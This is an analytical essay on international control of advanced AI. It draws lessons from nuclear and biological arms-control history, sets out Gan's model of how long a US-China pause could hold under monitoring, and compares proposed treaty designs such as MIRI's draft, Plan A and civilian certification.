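The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology less than a year after Hiroshima. In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. They thought inspections alone would be too weak. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

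Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in June, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all bombs within three months and keeping the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it.

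Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army, and they expected the United States to be the only country with it for many years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Any inspections thorough enough for Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

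The plan came early, but it doesn't test Forethought's argument for agreeing before anyone knows who will lead, because in 1946 the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't. Any order of steps therefore favoured one of them. In 1944, before the first test, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks. Bohr thought he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mostly wondered afterwards whether Bohr was a security risk.

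The United States and China are closer to level in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think equal power might have made a balanced bargain easier to find. They also show that ideas which normally sound naive can become official policy after a large enough shock. But support for those ideas was shallow, and the alternatives soon became extreme. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was sympathetic to pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

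### Test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers agreed on limits only after a near-disaster. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with the first push towards real nuclear arms control. The following August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which can be hard to tell from earthquakes, because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Both countries kept testing underground for decades.

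A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests still isn't in force, but governments built much of its monitoring network anyway. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed inspectors, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none is missing. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the treaty, although seven tried. North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

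The IAEA inspectors' worst failures were at sites they didn't know about. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while inspectors were checking their declared ones. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and the world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors follow up suspicions about undeclared sites, but each country has to accept it separately. Baker finds that the inspectors still depend on national intelligence agencies for tips.

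An AI agency would probably need such tips too, since a state that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so in a declared data centre. Its inspections would also be harder for states to accept. An inspector at a large AI data centre would learn more about the rest of a country's economy or army than an inspector at a reactor does, because nuclear power is a fairly isolated industry.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the Cold War superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This suggests that the United States and China might find it easier to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else than to limit their own.

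### Missile treaties and their inspections

In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972, the two countries could count missile silos by satellite well enough to sign the first strategic arms agreements without inspections. Smaller missiles on trucks were harder to count, so a ban on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors on the ground. American negotiators demanded access "anytime, anywhere" until officials in Washington realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either.

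Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Americans monitored missiles leaving one Soviet factory with a sensor that could tell whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Later treaties extended inspections to long-range missiles. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted warheads while soft covers hid their design.

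Inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START have a good record. Baker finds only one accusation of a serious secret violation of these treaties, when the United States said in 2014 that Russia had tested a banned missile. But it is hard to know whether inspectors would have caught the worst kind of cheating, keeping far more long-range weapons than allowed, because no country is widely thought to have tried it.

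Inspections also took decades to begin and were easily lost. The United States and the Soviet Union took 42 years after the first atomic bomb to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty's five-year extension, described in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, ran out in February 2026.

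### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972, governments agreed to a ban on biological weapons that included no inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme, partly because his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. The convention allows peaceful work on the same organisms. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

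The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992. Governments later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and would also expose defence and business secrets. This is almost exactly the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

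If the Biological Weapons Convention had required strict inspections, the Soviet Union would probably have refused to join. The United States lost little by complying alone, because it had already decided that it didn't need the weapons. It would lose much more by complying alone with a ban on advanced AI.

### Whether treaties stop what states want to build

In *Technological Change and Nuclear Arms Control* (1986), Ted Greenwood found no case in which an agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and could build. In a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he names only one possible case of an agreement holding back Soviet technology, a limit on the number of warheads per missile. A year later he thought the INF Treaty was arguably more significant, but noted that it stopped one use of a known technology, not the technology's development.

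Later events mostly support him. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, when it wanted wider defences. But the INF Treaty did more than his distinction suggests, because it kept weapons out of service without removing the ability to make them. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and for three decades the United States fielded no land-based missiles of the banned ranges, although it could easily have built them. It left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

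In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that verified agreements probably kept the nuclear race from getting worse. He and Greenwood can both be right, since a world with fewer missiles can be safer even if engineers keep improving them. This is less comforting for AI, because a treaty to halt frontier research would have to stop development itself, and Greenwood never saw an agreement do that. A treaty that allowed research and banned only the use of certain systems would have better precedents, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a system that escaped during testing.

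Greenwood's finding is less discouraging if the rivals face a trust dilemma, because a convincing treaty would then change what they want to build. The record he examines doesn't include a technology that governments feared they might lose control of.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable parts | Uranium, plutonium, missiles, silos | Chips and data centres, but not algorithms or copies of a model |
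| Civilian value | Mainly electricity | Useful in almost every industry |
| Speed of change | Years to develop a new missile | Months between models |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Visibility of tests | Sensors can detect explosions from far away | Outsiders may see power use, but not what a test found |
| Value of having more | Levels off once a state can survive an attack and retaliate | No obvious limit |

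AI looks harder to control than missiles in nearly every respect. Zaidi and Dafoe see no point at which a state would have enough AI, and this may be the most important difference. The superpowers could accept equal limits on missiles because each already had enough to retaliate, and a few hundred more wouldn't have changed much. The speed of construction is nearly as serious a problem. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, which is less time than diplomats usually need to settle a dispute about an inspection.

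The IAEA already inspects many private nuclear companies, so private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it seems. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would handicap their industries. The nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States could similarly offer American data centres for inspection.

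Chips are the feature of AI that most favours a treaty, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, while uranium comes from many places. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on very large training runs would be no harder than nuclear verification that has already worked. Inspectors would check that chips had a built-in mechanism, such as a log of their activity that nobody could alter unnoticed. By a rough estimate, these inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers have already told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

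To prepare, engineers would have to develop secure and affordable checks that protect secrets, and governments would have to start a limited inspection system before they needed a strong one. Baker recommends starting early with limited inspections because the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew that way. The IAEA's first inspections covered only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. The IAEA also adopted new methods faster when a majority vote was enough than when every country had to ratify them.

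All of this concerns the amount of computing and the rules for using it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. An inspector might therefore confirm that a company had stayed under a computing limit without knowing whether its model was dangerous. Baker also assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to evade the rules, and accepts that algorithms and data are harder to track.

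### Which cases fit AI best

Nuclear safeguards are the closest match for limits on compute. Both involve valuable civilian equipment, declared sites and the danger of secret ones. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better guide to rules on algorithms or model capabilities, because the forbidden work can look like ordinary research and doesn't need a conspicuous building. As developers learn to do more with less computing, controlling AI will probably become more like controlling biological weapons than nuclear material. Governments that want compute limits therefore have a good reason to agree on them soon.

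Analysts disagree about this history partly because they want different things from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. New START left each side with more than a thousand warheads but let each count the other's, which may disappoint someone who wants disarmament and satisfy someone who wants stability. Maurer finds that governments usually pursue several aims at once, as Nixon did with the missile defence treaty of 1972. A cap on computing could easily be just as ambiguous, with the United States describing its aim as stability and China describing it as advantage.

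They also disagree about whether governments act on the violations they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is so keen to protect the negotiating process that it avoids confronting violators and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019. That five-year delay was tolerable because medium-range missiles couldn't have given Russia control of the world. If a secret AI project could succeed within months, the other side would have to decide how to respond before it was sure that anyone had cheated.

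## How long an agreement to pause could hold

A government that discovers a rival's secret AI project must act before the project succeeds. The *response window* is the time between the start of a breakout and when the other side can no longer respond to it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long this window might be and shows that it shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply. His dates come from an illustrative example, so they are much less reliable than the mechanism behind them.

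### Why a six-month lead can last a year

If the United States stopped improving its best AI while China, six months behind, carried on, Gan estimates that China would need twelve months to catch up, because much of a follower's progress comes from the leader. The follower's developers can train on the outputs of better models and read about new methods or steal them, but they have less to copy as the gap closes.

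If the gap starts at 100 points, the follower closes 3.4 points a month through its own research, plus 13.2% of the remaining gap each month by copying. The initial rate is 16.6 points a month, which would close the whole gap in about six months if it held. But the rate falls to 10 points a month by the time the gap has halved, and to about 3.4 near the end, so the first half of the gap takes about four months to close and the second half about eight. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the initial gap, a is the number of points the follower closes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap it closes each month by copying.

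The twelve months are an input to Gan's model, though, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from these estimates to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from copying. In his full model, where AI also speeds up research, the share is 81%.

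The six-month lag is close to the seven-month American lead mentioned earlier, though the research group Epoch AI finds that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. How long a pause could last depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured.

### When one country slows down alone

Gan's scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. If both countries race, the overall chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start and shifts its research compute to safety, the chance falls to 29%.

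A joint pause of the same length lowers the risk only slightly more, to 27%. An agreement is valuable mainly because it can last longer. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or fall behind. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

Two of the domestic rules that Gan tests backfire when a follower is racing the leader. One is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows the leader whenever its estimated danger gets too high. The other lets the leader's researchers use only older AI models in their work. If Gan ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the limit on models lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the overall risk from 80% to 97%, and the limit on models raises it to 87%.

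| Leader's policy while the follower races | Overall risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Overall risk if the danger continues after one country finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
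| Only older models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

Both rules cause harm because they slow the leader late. A fixed limit on research compute works better because it spreads the delay more evenly. Even with a fixed limit, slowing the leader more doesn't always reduce the risk. The leader could cut research from half of its compute to just under 1% and still finish first, but the overall risk would be 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

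The AI Futures Project recommends slowing late, with good reason, because more capable AI can do more of the safety research. It also expects the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. The fixed rules in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, don't allow for such a change. A risk ceiling can cause long delays because it limits the danger but lets the schedule slip. Gan points out that a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling and a deadline only if it knows the least that safety research will achieve.

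The warning about domestic limits also depends on the main version's assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from both projects, for instance by using its AI to stop the other. Without that assumption, as the last column of the table shows, the two rules no longer raise the risk, but the leader's 12-month pause hardly lowers it.

A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving the rate at which the follower copies extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months and lowers the risk remaining after a pause of the maximum length from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, Gan's stand-in for chip controls, extends the catch-up time to 13.3 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Better security against copying might therefore gain more time than tighter chip controls, but Gan doesn't compare what the two would cost.

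### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan models an agreement as the prisoner's dilemma set out at the start, with joint restraint (C) worth 2.5, a lone advance (T) 3.2 and a race (R) 1.0. The two countries also pay for monitoring. If monitoring would expose a cheating rival an average of m times a month, and the response window is w months, the chance of exposing the rival in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

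If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get R. If it doesn't, the cheat gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C, or m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of exposing a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it is not exposed in time and loses 1.5 if it is.

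This level of monitoring makes cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Each country also has to agree to pay. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, and neither country will spend more than it gains by avoiding a race:

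m ≤ (C − R)/cost = 1.5/27 = 0.056

The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

### Why time runs out

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which leaves enough time to respond to a breakout. But both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The time to respond therefore shrinks, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

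| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a race is worth 1.0, and the value of the pause falls below that at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end on schedule before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which they never have, so the agreement can't start.

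Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader takes longer to restart its programme after an alarm. It ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Compute that doubles every three months also brings the end date forward to month 10.9. Doubling the length of the 18-month scenario barely changes the date.

A treaty standard of detecting cheating within a year would be adequate on the first day of this pause but not later. By month 12, a cheater could catch up in 8.6 months, so detection after ten months would meet the standard but come too late.

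Gan presents his result as a test for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. Plan A's figures for compute growth are slower than Gan's, which makes the test easier to pass. By month 18.9 of Gan's pause, compute has grown about ninefold. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for 2034 to 2040. At that rate, a ninefold increase would take between 3 and 9.5 years. But Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts, while Gan's pause starts much lower. In his model, research at the higher level goes ten times as fast with the same compute, so a secret project would probably catch up sooner.

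Forethought has its own reasons to worry about unused chips, which it calls "dry tinder". It relies on an estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an intelligence explosion that might have taken a year could take less than a day. Forethought would rather start by banning new chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. If compute didn't grow, Gan's window wouldn't shrink unless better algorithms leaked to secret projects.

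*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, defends the extra chips on the grounds that developers could use them to run safer but less efficient designs, and that inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas. Forethought accepts that this is a real advantage, but replies convincingly that countries can start with a freeze and build data centres later, whereas they will be very reluctant to destroy data centres they have already built.

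A treaty could also base its limits on how long a breakout would take, as the old nuclear deal with Iran did in aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes a target of two to three years for AI, so that the true figure would be at least one year even if the estimate were badly wrong. If the breakout time got too short, the authority in charge would lower the number of chips anyone could hold or order the destruction of the most capable models. This deals directly with the shrinking window, but companies would have to give up models they already sell.

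### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower that relies on its own research is harder to hold to a pause, because it doesn't slow down as it catches up. It also gains more from growing compute. When two countries are level, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. If any lead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress.

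| The two countries | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, 81% of follower's progress from copying | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 61% from copying | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| Six months apart, 41% from copying | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months apart, no copying | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Six months apart, no copying, equal compute | 4.4 | Never starts |
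| Level, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Level, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | Month 5.7 |
| Level, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Level, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

This complicates the argument that states should make a deal while neither knows who will win. States that are nearly equal have the most to gain from sharing the prize, but they have little time to respond if the other cheats. Cheaper monitoring helps them most. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would need a window of 3.45 months. The leader would have 4.4 months against a follower with equal compute, so an agreement that was impossible could at least begin.

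A clear lead doesn't always make an agreement last longer, because the follower may expect to do badly in a race. Gan's main example gives each country half of the strategic control at stake. If the leader would instead win 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. A leader with a six-month head start could well expect more than half, so month 18.9 is probably too late an estimate.

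The leader, the United States, might also cheat, for example by running a secret project. Gan assumes that throughout the pause, the follower would have 12 months to respond to such a project. If that window shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

### Adding safety research to the deal

The countries can make an agreement last longer by increasing its benefits. For example, a treaty could require the follower to match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. In Gan's simulation, where the follower otherwise learns about safety half as fast as the leader, this requirement cuts the risk under a 36-month joint pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

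Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay for more monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Cooperation now lasts until month 25.5. This gain disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

Inspectors would struggle to verify a promise to do only safety research during a pause. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from work on stronger models, because most research will probably mix the two. It suggests making companies publish what they do with the computing power they set aside for safety, which would leave them little reason to use it for a private advantage. Between rival states, publishing this work would also give the state that is behind more to copy.

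### Agreements that come too early

The risks in the game are 10% for a joint pause and 40% for a race. In the simulation that supplies Gan's other numbers, they are 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for an immediate race. When Gan puts the simulation's figures into the game, the pause can't hold at first.

A race is now worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, to each country. Waiting would be worth that much even if a catastrophe were certain. If the follower broke out, the leader would therefore do better to keep waiting than to race. The follower can work this out, so it expects no penalty, and no amount of monitoring will deter it.

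Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race easier to survive. After 6.1 months, the leader would rather race than wait, and its threat to restart becomes believable. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement lasts until month 10.4.

The problem arises only if the follower wants to break out. With these payoffs, a government would prefer joint restraint if it expected advancing alone to carry more than about a 29% risk. The two countries would then face a trust dilemma instead.

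Milder risks don't produce a long pause either. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25% risk, a race carries 28%. The threat to restart is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation lasts only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. At both risk levels that Gan takes from his simulations, an agreement with the usual monitoring cost ends well before month 18.9.

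A pause can also come too early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that if a long slowdown had begun before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers would later have had to throw away most of what they learned about safety. An early pause could also use up political support and leave the world with more chips when it ended. Still, the author guesses that even a crude ten-year slowdown would have a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20% for no slowdown and 95% for Plan A done well.

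The AI Futures Project warns that if states wait for the ideal moment to pause, AI may already have passed more dangerous levels by the time everyone agrees it has reached the chosen one.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring instead of estimating them. The model can therefore show what shortens or lengthens a pause, but not whether a real one would last 19 months or five years.

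The cost of monitoring covers only resources. It leaves out the secrets that inspectors might reveal to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider a major reason why arms control is rare. If each country valued the secrets it exposed at as much as the inspections cost, the effective cost of monitoring would double, and no agreement could start.

Even when a pause can work, a race remains a stable outcome. Both governments would prefer the least monitoring that deters cheating, because it costs the least. With that much monitoring, at the start of Gan's pause, a country that complies while its rival cheats gets about 0.73, but it would get 1.0 by racing too. If the rival complies, cheating and complying are worth the same, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. With the most monitoring the two would pay for, each needs to be only about 36% confident that the other will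 comply, but the monitoring then costs as much as they gain from the pause.

Gan also assumes that every alarm is true. In practice, a false alarm might restart the race.

Some of his assumptions make a breakout look more dangerous than it may be. The follower's window closes when it overtakes the frozen frontier. But in his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day still loses the race even if the leader waits the full 36 months, because the leader then restarts and reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it militarily.

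He also assumes the follower can run its entire normal research programme in secret. Plan A estimates a far smaller secret effort. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a figure that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if Washington enforced the deal competently. A smaller project would take longer to catch up, which would leave more time to find it.

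Other threats to a pause lie outside the model. For example, a new president could end a pause even if every inspector had found that it was working. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance of failure within five years would be about 29%. The paper itself estimates about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force a response.

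Gan also treats each review of the agreement separately. A government that expected the pause to fail in month 19 might start cheating in month 12. But the prospect of renewing the agreement many times could give both sides more reason to comply.

### What to measure

Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect Gan's date the most, so they are the best to estimate first. To estimate the cost of monitoring, governments could run trials in which one team tries to hide a training run and another looks for it. The results would show how quickly inspectors find a hidden project at a given budget, which would provide estimates of m and its cost. The trials should also record false alarms and any secrets the inspectors learn.

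It is harder to measure how much the follower depends on copying, because it could trail by seven months whether it copied almost everything or almost nothing. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This suggests that capabilities spread quickly, but it does not show how they spread. A better test would be how much Chinese developers slow down if American companies manage to stop them from training on the outputs of American models. If they hardly slow down, a pause would leave the United States much less than a year to respond to a breakout.

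The leader can hold drills to find out how long it needs to restart. In Gan's example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, so drills are an easy way to make a pause last longer.

Experiments can't measure how much a government values survival or control. But if the window and the price had been measured, negotiators could work backwards to find how much each side would have to gain from a pause for it to last five years, then judge whether either government values a pause that much.

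## What a treaty would limit, check and offer

Neither government can judge what a pause is worth until someone writes down what it would forbid and who would check compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Plan A would let AI advance slowly to the level of top human experts under joint American and Chinese supervision, and then pause. A less restrictive proposal from 2023 would let frontier development continue but require countries to regulate their civilian AI companies to a common standard.

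### A halt, a slowdown and a certificate

MIRI's draft appeared in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so their draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one. The limits count operations, the individual calculations that chips perform while training a model:

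- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Training below 10^22 operations needs no permission.
- Developers may train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 operations.

The ban would cover new models trained with less computation than some that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train a similar model from scratch.

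Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner running a cluster of that size at half its top speed could break the monitoring rule in about two weeks, by reaching 10^22 operations, but would need about four years to reach 10^24 and break the outright ban.

The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add the restrictions as political support grew. But they want the limits in place before anyone trains a dangerous system, because inspectors would then have to police everyone running it as well as everyone training new ones.

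The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year story about what governments should do, in which they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained its four principles in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments would forbid AI systems to improve themselves rapidly, make developers publish nearly all their research, let companies in many countries catch up, and keep the means to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapsed.

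Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped with the writing of the plan, describes how it would work. The two governments take joint control of new chips, find existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train stronger models under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at the level of top human experts and use those models to work on alignment.

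Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the lighter scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, based on how well they regulate AI. It would borrow from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee their airlines. Members could refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

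| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | The United States and China | The United States and China | Any states that adopt the standards |
| What it limits | Large training runs and some research | Rapid self-improvement, and capabilities above a rising ceiling | Civilian AI that falls short of the standards |
| Who checks | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Auditors and devices from both countries | An international body that audits regulators |
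| What members gain | Safety, and AI chips for permitted uses | Safety, frontier models and a share of the wealth | Trade in AI products and chips |
| What outsiders face | No AI chips, then sanctions, then disruption | No unlicensed chips | Trade bans |
| When it ends | When alignment is solved, perhaps after decades | Around 2040, or later if alignment takes longer | No planned end |

Certification needs the least trust, because a country must let others inspect its regulators but not necessarily its data centres. A few large economies could start it without waiting for the United States and China to agree. But it covers only civilian AI, so a government could do its most dangerous work in a military laboratory. It would also be hard to enforce while either the United States or China stayed out, because AI probably now has some part in making most traded goods, and few countries could afford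 to refuse everything made with American or Chinese AI. The scheme is much better suited to dealing with fraud, unsafe products and careless companies than with a race between two governments.

### Finding the chips

The other two designs depend on knowing where the chips are. The United Nations scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. New chips are the easiest to track, since only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could follow each batch from the factory to a licensed site.

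Chips already in use would be harder to find. Investigators would combine sales records with compulsory reporting, satellite images, electricity use and tips from intelligence agencies. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects these methods to find 98.5% of them. Scher and colleagues consider the search essential even though new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

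The same missing 1.5% matters more under a halt than under a slowdown. In Plan A the supervised companies keep advancing, so a secret project would have to advance faster than they do with a tiny fraction of their computing power. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under MIRI's draft nobody is supposed to advance, so a secret project with the same chips could overtake everyone by making modest progress. Scher and colleagues therefore have a strong reason to restrict research too, because the secret project could otherwise collect new ideas from outside.

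Once inspectors know where a chip is, they need to make sure it stays there. They could start immediately with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. Alternatively, a mechanism on the chip could prove its location remotely, which would spare governments many visits. But Scher and colleagues warn that such techniques are at an early stage and that an owner could defeat some of them by not installing an update.

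### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can't tell from camera footage whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. They have several other ways to find out, all less mature than counting chips.

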